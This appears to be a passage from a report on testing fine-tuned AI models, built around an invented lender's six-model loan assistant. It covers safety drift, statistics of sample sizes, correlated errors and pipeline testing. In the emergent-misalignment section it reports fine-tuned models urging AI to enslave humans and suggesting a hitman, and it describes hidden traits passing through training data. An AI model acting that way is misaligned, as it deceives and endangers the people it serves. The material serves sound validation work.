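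Much of this damage was reversible. One model fine-tuned for legal work refused 51.9% of harmful requests, down from 80.3% before fine-tuning. A quick correction to its weights raised that to 72.8%, and repeating the fine-tuning with a safety constraint raised it to 93.6%. A rate above the original may mean the model has become too cautious, so a repaired model needs testing too.

Two studies used training data similar to what a business would have. *Lost in Refusal* fine-tuned a model to summarise articles. The summaries improved by 8.18 points on a standard measure of overlap with reference summaries, but the rate of unsafe answers in Korean rose by 4.5 percentage points. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* used 5,000 real customer support messages from a booking service. Fine-tuning reduced the share of harmful requests that the models firmly refused from 42.6% on average to single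 digits. The results were worst when the messages contained personal data, some of which then leaked into harmful answers. The lender was therefore right to remove names from its summariser's training data.

The language of the test also matters. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* covered nine languages and found that compliance with harmful requests rose fourfold in some settings, an increase that did not show up in scores for general ability.

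Most of these studies measure refusals. A lower refusal rate may do no direct harm in the lender's summariser, which sees only loan files and is unlikely to be asked for help with a crime. But it shows that ordinary work examples can change behaviour that nobody was trying to change. The lender should worry more about other behaviour that could shift unnoticed, such as how the summariser handles contradictory documents or applicants with foreign names.

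### Models tuned for medicine, law and finance

Other studies from 2026 found smaller or less consistent effects. Paramkusham fine-tuned three models with 1 to 2.6 billion parameters for healthcare, law and finance, in 216 runs. For the two models with effective safety training, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests they failed to refuse by only 3.3 percentage points on average, and by 10.3 points at most. The third, TinyLlama, had refused nothing before fine-tuning, so the test could hardly detect any damage.

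On a truthfulness benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, Gemma 2's score fell from 0.531 to 0.462 after healthcare training, while Llama 3.2's rose by about 0.02 after training on law or finance.

In an earlier version of Paramkusham's study, Llama 3.2 appeared to comply with 70% of harmful requests after legal training. The scoring program searched for phrases like "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, so it missed refusals that the model wrote with a curly one. Correcting the program reduced the figure to 10.2%. Anyone who relies on an automatic score should read a sample of the answers behind it.

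*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compared 14 medical models with their general counterparts. Each model received 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. Seven of the 14 medical models were safer than their counterparts, and the average difference was small enough to be chance. Even within the MedGemma family, the smaller model was less safe than its counterpart and the larger one was safer.

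Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, studied a kind of failure closer to the lender's concerns. They gave seven models clinical cases in tidy form, then again with realistic complications. All seven did well on the tidy versions. When a patient's account contradicted the medical evidence, a general Qwen model reversed 27.3% of its previously correct judgements, and a medically tuned version reversed 50%. When the researchers changed only the patient's demographic details, the general model's assessment changed in 6 of 40 pairs and the medical version's in 13. These results show that a model can do well on tidy cases and still fail on more realistic ones. They come from one pair of models and a few dozen cases, so they don't show that medical training usually makes models more prone to these failures.

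The largest comparison, *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, covers 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones. Models often improved on some safety tests and got worse on others. Because the results are so mixed, neither the base model's scores nor the experience of another firm in the same field can replace the lender's own tests.

### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on one kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, call this emergent misalignment, and first reported it in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o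 gave none. Some answers claimed that AI should enslave humans, and one suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. With GPT-4.1, the rate of harmful or hostile answers was about 50%.

Two control experiments help explain the result. Models trained on secure code did not show this change, and neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user in the training examples had explicitly asked for flaws, for example to teach a class. The researchers therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the examples matters as well as their content.

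The effect also appears outside programming. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* describes models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice on extreme sports. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters gave misaligned answers between 18% and 39% of the time, compared with 6% for a similar model trained on insecure code.

The leading explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text, including villains, and that the bad examples strengthen one of them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found support for this in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened internal patterns linked to deception, sarcasm and manipulation. Adjusting individual patterns could bring a misaligned model's answers back to nearly normal. The researchers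 also traced the patterns to stories about villains and domination in a collection of web documents. Fine-tuning on those human-written documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial question-and-answer pairs based on them did.

This matters for judging the risk to an ordinary company, whose old letters and reports are mostly written by people. Other findings are reassuring too. Betley and colleagues found the effect nearly absent in weaker models. They also describe later work in which the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure, and a small amount of further training on good examples greatly reduced it.

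Repairs can go wrong. In one experiment in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), suppressing the unwanted character during low-rank fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 4.75% to 1.6%. In another, which used a different model and trained all its weights, steering away from that character raised the rate from about 24% to about 51%. The second result comes from a single training run for each setting, but it is a good reason to test a model after repairing it.

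The lender might accidentally train its letter-writing model on bad advice if the training data included old letters that misled applicants about their right to complain. A few such letters probably wouldn't change the model's character, but they could still teach it to write misleading letters. A refusal test might miss a change in character, because models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests. The lender should also ask the model ordinary open-ended questions, some in the same format as the training examples, because Betley and colleagues saw more misalignment when the formats were similar.

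### Subliminal learning

Someone who reads the training data can see harmful examples in it, but Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can also pick up a trait from data that never mentions it. They gave one model, the teacher, a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second model, the student, learned from the numbers and came to prefer owls too. According to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*, students in one test named owls over 60% of the time, compared with a baseline of about 12%. Misaligned behaviour could pass from teacher to student in the same way.

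The effect appears mainly when the teacher and student come from the same base model. Nature Asia's (2026) summary of the version published in *Nature* adds that the researchers tested simple traits, such as favourite animals and trees, and that it's unclear how more complex traits might spread.

Later work suggests that the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open-weight models and varied the training method. In one case a Qwen model's rate of naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, but it was only 12.9% when the researchers removed the standard opening instruction that the model had seen during training. The effect was weak when the matrices used in low-rank adaptation (LoRA) were very thin or very wide, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

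This is only partly reassuring for the lender, because it used low-rank adaptation for its summariser. Products also normally give a model the same opening instruction in use as in training, and the effect was usually strongest when the two matched. The lender can lower the risk by generating training examples with a model built on a different base from the summariser's, and a tester can check this in the summariser's inventory entry. When teacher and student share a base, the tester should test the student for the teacher's known faults, because reading the examples may not reveal them.

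### Sorting models by the harm they could do

No company can test every model for everything, so it first sorts them into risk tiers. The size of a model is a poor guide. A better one is what happens when the model is wrong, how soon somebody would notice, and whether the company could put it right. The invented lender might sort its models like this:

| Tier | Models | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| High | Credit scorer, document reader, summariser | A mistake can lead straight to a wrong refusal, and the officer may have no reason to doubt it |
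| Medium | Retriever, letter writer, checker | A mistake can mislead an officer or applicant, but the rule or the letter is there for someone to read |
| Low | None of the six | A model that sorts staff emails into folders would belong here |

A model can belong in different tiers for different uses, so McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI*, which draws on a survey of European banks, recommends giving each use its own tier. If another department borrows the lender's email sorter to identify complaints, a mistake could leave a complaint unanswered, so the sorter's original tier does not apply to the new use.

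There is a good case for testing low-risk models lightly. Testing the email sorter takes up time that testers could spend on the credit scorer. Some tests would also be pointless, since a model that can only choose a folder can't write a dangerous answer. In Risk.net's *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*, banks complain that they use scarce staff to validate models of limited importance.

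About 30% of institutions in ProSight's survey don't validate their lowest-risk models at all, while roughly three quarters fully validate their highest-risk ones at least every two years. The US guidance of April 2026 allows banks to limit their work on immaterial models to identifying them and watching for changes that would make them material. That seems reasonable as long as someone is assigned to watch for those changes. A light regime for the email sorter could be a few hundred test emails before launch, a monthly review of its mistakes, and a new decision about its risk tier whenever its use changes.

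### Running the tests

To test a model on its job, the lender sets aside real cases left out of its training data and has experienced staff agree on the correct results. The set should include blurred scans, missing pages and contradictory documents, since the tidy cases used by Shen and colleagues did not reveal the failures that mattered. The lender should also report results separately for each language and type of document, because a good average can hide a bad result for a small group.

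The tests outside the job depend on what the model can output and who can reach it:

| What to test | Example for the lender's summariser |
|---|---|
| Steadiness under contradiction | A payslip and a bank statement give different incomes; does the summary mention both? |
| Equal treatment | The same file with a different name, sex or nationality |
| Leaks of training data | Summaries checked for details from old applications |
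| General conduct | Ordinary open-ended questions, and a standard set of harmful requests |
| Other languages | The same tests in every language that applicants use |

The lender then runs the same tests on the base model, with the same instructions, to learn what fine-tuning changed. Only the cases where one model passes and the other fails are informative. Suppose both models receive 1,000 test files. On 30 of them only the fine-tuned model fails, and on 12 only the base model fails. If fine-tuning had made no difference, each of those 42 failures would be equally likely to come from either model. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 12 would then occur less than 1% of the time, so fine-tuning probably did some damage.

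The credit scorer and the document reader have no base model available for comparison, so the lender compares each new version with the previous one. It shouldn't expect the document reader's vendor to have tested it already. Almost half of ProSight's respondents said that no more than 10% of their vendors provide evidence of independent validation.

A company has to repeat the tests after each retraining, even if the method and the data stay the same. Paramkusham trained Gemma 2 for finance three times with the same recipe, changing only the random starting conditions. The recipe mixed in general examples of good answers to preserve safety. The three models failed to refuse 2%, 15% and 69.5% of harmful requests.

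### How many tests are enough

Suppose the lender tests its document reader on 3,000 payslips and finds no errors. The true error rate may still be above zero, because a rare error can fail to turn up by luck. If the reader fails on each payslip with probability p, and the results are independent, the chance of n correct results in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, the chance of a clean run is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. A higher error rate would make a clean run even less likely. The lender can therefore say, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 0.1%. If the true rate were 0.1% or more, at least 95% of such test runs would have turned up an error. Dividing 3 by the number of clean tests gives approximately the same limit.

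Now suppose all six models pass 3,000 tests each. Each of the six statements has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of these, 6 × 5% = 30%. We can therefore be at least 70% confident that all six are correct, or about 74% (0.95⁶) if the six sets of tests are independent.

To be 95% confident in all six at once, the lender can share the 5% among them, allowing each a 0.83% chance of being wrong. It then needs enough tests that 0.999ⁿ is no more than 0.0083:

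n = ln(0.05 ÷ 6) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 4,800

That makes about 28,800 tests for the six models, compared with 18,000 before. The required number also depends heavily on the error rate that the company is willing to accept:

| Error rate to rule out | Clean tests for one model | Clean tests for each of six, all holding together |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 300 | about 480 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,800 |
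| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 48,000 |

The risk tiers can help set each model's error limit. A limit of 1% may be fine for an email sorter, while the lender might want 0.1% for its document reader. Even at 0.1%, up to 20 of 20,000 applications a year could contain a misread figure. These limits apply to each model separately, so they don't cover faults that appear only when the models are combined.

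Several common shortcuts make the result look stronger than it is.

- Reusing the same cases: if the lender makes 3,000 tests by writing 30 versions of each of 100 payslips, the results aren't independent. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions and ρ measures how alike their results are. With ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 tests are worth about 194, and the limit rises from 0.1% to about 1.5%.
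- Testing easy cases: the limit applies only to payslips like the ones in the test. A clean run on printed payslips says nothing about handwritten ones.
- Starting again after a failure: if the lender finds one error, it can't discard the run and repeat it until one comes out clean. A plan that allows for one error needs about 4,750 tests to support the same 0.1% limit, and the lender has to choose that plan in advance.
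- Trusting the scorer: if the program that marks the answers catches only 80% of errors, a clean run of 3,000 supports a limit of 0.125%.

### Who does the testing

Testing each model is likely to be hard for a company with a small testing team, as even banks are struggling with validation. The number of validations at the banks in McKinsey's survey rose by more than 10% in a year, and about 80% of the banks expect more models to need validation the following year. Respondents to ProSight's survey reported staff shortages at banks of every size, and most often named cost (69%) and talent (55%) as the obstacles to doing more. *Model Risk Benchmarking* also found that teams were taking on more AI work without additional resources.

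McKinsey estimates that automation can cut the time for a validation by 30 to 50%. If a bank halved the time and its number of validations grew 10% a year, its workload would return to the original level in about seven years. A company that replaced one rented model with six of its own would still have three times the work after halving the time, if each new model took as long to validate as the old one. Narrow models should be quicker to test because each has only one job, but testing how they behave outside that job won't shrink as much.

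Banks have automated less of this than the estimate might suggest. In McKinsey's survey, only 4% had built dedicated tools for validating generative AI, and another 43% were working on them. Testers commonly have one language model mark another's answers, which makes it practical to run thousands of tests. However, *Model Risk Benchmarking* found that few lenders let such a system approve a model without human involvement. That caution seems right, given how badly a single apostrophe threw off Paramkusham's scoring program. The lender can have staff mark a few hundred answers, including some known failures, and measure how many failures the automatic marker misses. It should also choose a marker built on a different base model from the one under test, because two models with the same base may share weaknesses.

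For now, most institutions rely on people to catch their AI's errors during use. In ProSight's survey, 71% used human review, while only 10% measured how often the AI made things up and 6% tested it for bias. But Risk.net's study found that few banks formally evaluate whether their human reviewers catch mistakes. The lender could test this by occasionally putting a deliberate error in the summary of an application it has already decided, and counting how many of these errors its loan officers notice.

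## Testing the whole product

Even if all six of the invented lender's models passed their own tests, the assistant could still mishandle more than one application in ten. The six test reports would not show this, because many failures in such a product arise from interactions between the models.

### How small errors add up

Suppose each model gets 98% of applications right, and an application comes out right only if all six models do. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so one model's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. The share of applications that the assistant gets right is then

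0.98⁶ ≈ 88.6%

For the whole assistant to reach 98%, each of its six models would have to reach 0.98^(1/6), or about 99.7%. That means making about a sixth as many mistakes as a model at 98%.

Assuming that the six models' errors are independent gives a result close to the worst case. If no two models' errors ever fell on the same application, 12% of applications would go wrong, compared with only 2% if the same messy applications confused every model. The six test reports aren't enough to work out where the assistant's accuracy on whole applications falls between 88% and 98%, but even a small test of whole applications gives a rough idea. If the true figure is 88.6%, a test of forty applications has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one failure.

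The true figure could also fall outside that range. The lender tested its summariser on correct numbers and relevant rules, but in the assistant the summariser gets whatever the reader and the retriever produce, and it may do worse with that input. A later model or a loan officer may also correct an earlier mistake, which would raise the figure.

### Why a checker misses more than expected

When models make errors on the same cases, a chain in which every step has to be right fails less often, but a checker is much less useful. The lender's checker is worth having only if it is right when the letter writer is wrong.

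*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. The overlap was larger for models from the same company or with the same architecture. It was also larger for more accurate models, even those from different companies, so models' errors may not become more independent as the models improve.

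Two related Llama models gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. For a Google model and one from the company Writer, the figure was 99.87%, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A company that used one of these two models to check the other would have mistaken their agreement for independent confirmation.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same mistake. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate of shared error is

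p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the lender's letter writer misreads 5% of files and its checker misreads 10%. A wrong letter goes out when both misread the same file in the same way:

| Correlation between their errors | Letters that go out wrong | Share of the letter writer's errors that the checker misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 49% |
| 0.69, the highest possible at these error rates | 5% | 100% |

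A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.25 between the answers of 15 open-weight models that judged the same statements. They warn that the correlation may be higher when one model judges text that another wrote, as the lender's checker does.

The usual remedy is to choose a checker from a different model family. In the same study, this lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 when the researchers read the models' judgements from their internal activity. The rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when they read the models another way. A checker from a different family is still worth having, but the lender shouldn't accept a less accurate one to get it.

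Adding more checkers doesn't help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families vote on how pairs of sentences relate to each other. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, against about 94% if the models had erred independently. The best single model scored 71.8%. Kohli calculated the panel's worth with the same kind of correction that shrinks a set of near-identical test cases:

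9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes

The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, and an answer counted as right if it matched what most of 100 human readers said, so the gap may be smaller on clear-cut facts like an applicant's income. Still, when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong about one time in eleven, so unanimity is a poor basis for sending a letter without human review.

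The lender can find some checker errors without knowing the correct answers. It gives the checker the same file with two letters, one stating that the applicant's income is above the limit and the other that it is below. If the checker passes both, it has made a mistake. This test adapts a method that Gorbett and colleagues used on pairs of models. It misses a checker that consistently gets the facts backwards, because such a checker rejects the true letter and passes the false one without contradicting itself.

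### Fair parts and an unfair whole

Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved in *Fairness Under Composition* that a system can be unfair even if every part of it is fair. They mostly use a strict definition of fairness that requires people who are alike for the purpose of a decision to have similar chances.

The main example is advertising. Two equally qualified people visit a website with room for one advert. An employer has a 50% chance of bidding for each of them. A seller of household goods, which outbids the employer whenever both bid, bids for the first visitor 60% of the time and the second 20%, because the first is likelier to buy. The first visitor therefore has a 20% chance of seeing the job advert (0.4 × 50%) and the second a 40% chance (0.8 × 50%), even though each advertiser treated both visitors fairly by the standards of its own task.

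A loan application has a simpler structure because the applicant has to pass every step. Suppose the invented lender applies an affordability limit and then a minimum credit score. Group A passes each filter 80% of the time and group B 68%, so B's pass rate is 85% of A's at both. Each filter clears the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment guidelines that treats a ratio below 80% as a warning sign of discrimination. Together they don't:

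| | Group A | Group B | B as a share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affordability limit | 80% | 68% | 85% |
| Credit score | 80% | 68% | 85% |
| Both | 64% | 46.2% | 72% |

The last row assumes that, within each group, passing one filter doesn't change the chance of passing the other. This is unlikely to be exactly true, since a low income hurts an applicant at both. If the same people failed both filters, the ratio would stay at 85%. With other overlaps it could be anywhere from 45% to 113%, and at the top of that range group B would do better than group A. Separate fairness reports on the two filters would be the same in all of these cases, so the lender has to measure approval rates for the whole process.

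Equal pass rates don't guarantee an equal result either. Dwork and Ilvento describe a group whose members each have a 75% chance of passing, and another in which half are certain to pass and half have a 50% chance. Both groups have a 75% pass rate. If everyone applies to two lenders that decide independently, 93.75% of the first group and 87.5% of the second get at least one loan. If one lender instead requires everyone to pass two such filters, 56.25% of the first group and 62.5% of the second pass both.

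They also show that parts that look unfair on their own can combine into a fair system. The lender therefore shouldn't replace a filter just because it looks unfair when tested alone, and should first check how approvals change without it.

### The supply chain as a graph

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes such products formally as graphs. Each model or dataset is a point, with an arrow from it to anything that depends on it. Everything upstream of a component is its ancestor. In the invented lender's graph, arrows run from the shared base model to the summariser and the letter writer, and from the reader to the scorer.

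The graph makes several problems easier to define. The accountability horizon, for example, is the number of steps upstream that the lender can see. Beyond it, the vendor's reader and the lender's own base model might share a flawed dataset. If the vendor changes the reader, the lender may be unable to restore the old behaviour by adjusting the scorer. The graph can also contain a loop, such as when the lender trains its next letter writer on letters that the current one wrote.

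Their main theorem concerns explanations. A lender that must explain a refusal can estimate how a small change in each input would affect the result. If it can run the whole system, it makes small changes to an application and watches the score. If it can't run its suppliers' models, it has to combine the explanations they provide, each of which contains some error. For a chain of d models, the expected squared error of the combined explanation is at most

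a^(d−1) × (the error at the start) + b(1 + a + … + a^(d−2))

where a and b depend on the models and on how noisy their explanations are. If a is greater than 1, this limit grows exponentially with the length of the chain. At a = 2, a six-model chain could multiply the initial error by 32. Hopkins and colleagues also show that the limit is tight, so they couldn't have proved a generally lower one.

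In simulations with small neural networks, the combined explanations differed more from the true ones as the chains grew longer and wider. Following them also tended to require people to change more than necessary. For example, a refused applicant might pay off a debt that had little effect on her score. A company that can run its whole product should therefore use it to generate explanations, although each explanation can take hundreds or thousands of runs.

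In another experiment, researchers trained more than 10,000 image models to see how a fairness rule imposed on a base model affects models fine-tuned from it. The more strictly the base model followed the rule, the more accuracy the fine-tuned models lost for a given level of fairness, even when their developers wanted a different kind of fairness. The lender can't remove such a constraint by improving its own training data.

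### What gets lost between models

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that auditors test either a model alone or a finished application without looking inside it, and so miss how the components inside it affect one another. In their invented example, an employee tells a workplace chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. One component adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and another concludes from these that he is in a mental health crisis. The chatbot replies as if to a patient, and the company receives a formal report, even though each component did roughly what its developer intended.

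The argument is persuasive but conceptual, and one piece of evidence is weaker than it looks. Neumann and Singh cite Hopkins and colleagues for the claim that performance degrades in chains of small models. But that experiment measured only how faithful the explanations were, and Hopkins and colleagues noted that untrained networks would have worked just as well.

A later paper, *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), provides better evidence. It tested 21 open-weight models with 1 to 24 billion parameters on mathematics problems, splitting the work into stages and using the same model for every stage. It compared two versions of this chain. In the strict version, each stage received only the previous stage's output. In the other, each stage also received the original problem.

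Google's Gemma 3 12B lost the most accuracy in their main tests. It solved 79.5% of the problems when working alone in a single step, 55.5% in a chain where every stage could see the original problem, and 15.0% in the strict chain. Most of the other models also lost accuracy in the strict chain. Accuracy didn't improve when the researchers supplied the problem with nearly all its words blanked out, so the benefit of seeing the original problem came from its information, not the added length.

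The size of the loss depended largely on what a stage passed on. Chains lost 15.2 percentage points on average when a stage listed only the quantities and the question, but 3.9 when it restated the problem. In a three-stage version, asking Gemma to keep "every relationship stated between them" cut its loss from 36.5 points to 7.0. A small change to the instructions of the lender's summariser, such as asking it to state which document each figure came from, could matter as much.

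These chains used general models that were not fine-tuned for their stages, so the losses in a commercial product could be much smaller. Fin's team judged its summariser partly by how many conversations the whole agent could then answer, which would have exposed such a loss.

The same team then deliberately put errors into the chain in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026). The first stage always passed on a false calculation and a wrong answer. Four models kept only 23% to 67% of the accuracy they had without the fault. When the later stages could see the original problem, the models kept 69% to 96%. The model at the top of both ranges solved so few problems in the chain even without the fault that the fault had no detectable effect on it.

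The researchers also tried adding an inspector, a model that reviews the other models' work. An inspector given the original problem raised accuracy by 36 to 61 percentage points more than one without it. With two of the four models, the inspector without the problem changed no results.

The lender's checker has this weakness, which is why it passed the letter in the made-up example of a wrong refusal. If the lender gave the checker the payslip itself, it would have some chance of catching the error.

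### Running the tests

An end-to-end test covers everything from what the customer provides to what the customer receives. The lender sets aside past applications, as it does for its component tests. But here staff decide the correct outcome of each whole application from the original documents, without seeing the assistant's work. The lender then runs the applications through the same versions, instructions and connecting code it will use for customers. It marks the decision, the officer's page and the letter separately, and compares approval rates between groups. Some runs should include loan officers, since they are part of the product.

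Ordinary applications may contain few errors at any particular joint, the point where one model hands data to another. The lender can add some deliberately, as in the test of its loan officers, and count how many the rest of the assistant catches:

| Joint | Deliberate fault | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Reader to scorer | Change an income of €3,200 to €2,300 | Someone compares it with the payslip before a refusal |
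| Retriever to summariser | Supply last year's lending rule | The summary shows the rule's date, and the officer notices |
| Summariser to loan officer | Leave out a bank statement that contradicts the payslip | The officer opens the file |
| Letter writer to checker | Give a false reason for the refusal | The checker blocks the letter |

If nobody catches a planted fault, the lender knows that a real error at that handoff would reach the applicant. It can then add a check there or show the original document to the next model. Bu and colleagues tested seven models in a setup where one handoff lost information. For all seven, showing the original problem to the stage after the loss worked better than showing it to the stage before.

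Some pairs of models need their own tests because they exchange unusual data. A German payslip may show €3,200 as "3.200,00", which a program that expects English notation could read as 3.2. An applicant may have two employers, be paid in Swiss francs, or submit a bank statement too long for the summariser. The lender can generate thousands of such cases for the reader and the scorer, and often doesn't need an expert to mark them, because the output figure should match the input figure.

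If a product has a router, its overall accuracy can be very misleading. Suppose the lender adds a second reader for handwritten payslips, which make up a tenth of the total. The new reader misreads 3% of them, while the old one misreads 40%. Two routers each send about 95% of all payslips to the right reader:

| | Handwritten payslips sent to the right reader | Handwritten payslips misread |
|---|---|---|
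| Router 1, equally good on both kinds | 95% | 4.9% |
| Router 2, 99% right on printed payslips | 60% | 17.8% |

The lender should therefore report a router's mistakes separately for each kind of input. It should also send a sample of cases to every model that could handle them, because otherwise it never learns whether another model would have done better.

That sample can also be used to check whether a router between general models is worth having. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that no router can get a question right if every available model gets it wrong. All 67 models in the study failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from correlations between pairs of models. Chen also tested four routers on a pool of 15 models. The best router scored 90.6%, against 90.1% for always using the best single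 model, a difference that could be due to chance. Sending scans to a form reader is an easier routing task, but a company routing between similar models should always compare the result with using the best one throughout.

### 729 combinations

A test covers only the model versions used in it. Suppose each of the lender's six models has three live versions: the current one, the previous one kept as a backup, and a new one on trial with a few applicants. The assistant could then run in 3⁶ = 729 combinations. Testing each on 3,000 applications would take almost 2.2 million runs.

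A better version of one model doesn't always improve the product, so the lender can't skip these tests when it upgrades a model. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied a system that detects cars and pedestrians, and showed that improving one model can make a later one worse, even after the later one has been retrained on the new output. One cause is that a model's own test may reward output that the next model doesn't need, or ignore something it does need.

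The lender's reader could easily have this problem. Suppose the old version misreads 1% of incomes and leaves another 4% blank, which a person then fills in. The new version leaves none blank but misreads 2%. Tested on its own, the reader's accuracy rises from 95% to 98%, but the number of wrong incomes that reach the scorer doubles.

Repairing a model can also improve its own score more than it improves the product. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) describes a photo-captioning system in which people corrected the output of one component at a time. Correcting the language model's output increased the number of satisfactory captions by only 3%, compared with 27% for correcting the component that chose the final caption. Even when given a corrected list of activities, the language model could write "A woman holding an office".

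The lender can test every pairing of model versions without testing all 729 combinations. Six models form 15 pairs, and each pair has nine possible combinations of versions, which makes 135 pairings in all. Fewer than twenty well-chosen versions of the assistant include every pairing at least once. Testing them would expose a fault between two particular model versions, but could miss one that needs three.

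Fewer combinations are usually better. The lender can treat six particular model versions as one release, test them together, and allow only that release and one candidate to run. This works only for models whose versions the lender controls. If the vendor runs the document reader on its own computers and updates it without notice, the lender's last end-to-end test may not apply to the current product.

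### Comparing the two kinds of test

End-to-end tests take more work per case but measure the product's error rate more directly. If the lender wants to show that the whole assistant's error rate is below 0.1%, the sample-size rule requires about 3,000 whole applications without an error. To show the same with component tests, it would need to show that each of the six models has an error rate below a sixth of that limit, which takes about 172,000 error-free tests in total. If an expert needs 30 minutes to settle a whole application and two minutes to mark a component's output, the end-to-end tests take 1,500 hours and the component tests about 5,700. The component tests would also miss any error that arises at a joint between models.

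| | Component tests | End-to-end tests |
|---|---|---|
| After changing one model | Cheap: repeat that model's tests | Expensive: run every model again |
| Rare inputs | Easy to feed to a model in thousands | Hard, because each needs a complete application |
| Lost information and mismatched formats | Missed | Found, if the test applications trigger them |
| Fairness of the final decision | Missed | Found |
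| Two errors that cancel out | Both found | Missed |
| Which model is at fault | Usually clear | Often unclear |

The cancelling errors in the table are easy to overlook. If the reader overstates incomes and the scorer scores too harshly, the decisions may look right until somebody fixes one of them. It makes sense to test each model first, because there is little point in assembling parts that don't work, and then spend most of the expert time on whole applications. After a small change, the lender can repeat the changed model's tests, the tests of its joints with other models, and a few hundred whole applications. Finding the cause of a failure requires records from inside the chain, which "Tracing a failure and changing a model" covers.

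### When separate parts make errors easier to catch

Someone who favours small models could reply that a single large model also works through a task in steps and makes mistakes along the way, but that these mistakes are harder to see. *CodeWalk* (2026) tested models on working out how the running time of linked programs grows. Kimi K3's accuracy fell from 63.8% with no linking to 38.8% with ten steps. With six separate models, the lender can at least read what passes between them and stop a mistake before it spreads.

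If a check after each step caught and corrected 80% of its errors, each step's error rate would fall from 2% to 0.4%, and the whole assistant would get 97.6% of applications right instead of 88.6%. If the checks caught only half the errors, because they shared the models' blind spots, the assistant would get 94.1% right.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) also provides some experimental support. It compared single agents with groups of agents in 260 set-ups. Groups that worked without checking each other amplified errors 17.2 times, while those with a central coordinator that checked their work amplified them 4.4 times. With a coordinator, splitting up a financial analysis task improved performance by 80.8% over a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent.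 These were general models working as a team, so the figures don't transfer directly to a chain of specialists. The study also found no clear link between error amplification and final performance, so the amplification figures are less important than they sound.

The argument for separate parts therefore holds under fairly specific conditions. The task has to divide into pieces that don't depend much on information left behind in earlier ones. The models have to pass on outputs a checker can verify, like an income or the number of a lending rule, rather than a page of fluent summary, which is much harder to check. The checker also needs the original document and the power to stop the application.

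The lender's reader meets these conditions better than its summariser does. On a payslip, gross pay minus deductions should equal net pay, and the net pay should appear on the bank statement a few days later. A few lines of ordinary code can check both before the figures reach any other model, and that code doesn't share a base model with the reader.

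## Tracing a failure and changing a model

Even with such checks, some wrong letters will reach applicants. When an applicant complains months later, the lender has to find out what its assistant did with her application and which model, if any, went wrong. If one did, the lender has to change it without breaking the other five.

### What to log

The models may have changed since the decision, so running the application again could give a different answer. The invented lender therefore needs a log from which somebody can reconstruct the old decision without guessing:

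| Record | Example | What the lender can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The scans, the time and a case number that all six models' records share | Which records belong together |
| Route | The reader for printed payslips; the summariser ran twice after a timeout | Whether the case took the usual path |
| Versions | The hash, prompt and settings of each model, and the version of the connecting code | Whether the fault is still in the product |
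| Intermediate outputs | The reader's figures, the summary, the score, the draft letter | Where the wrong figure first appeared |
| Retrieved data | The lending rule as it read that day | Whether the rule or the model was at fault |
| Human actions | What the officer opened, changed and decided | Whether anyone looked at the payslip |

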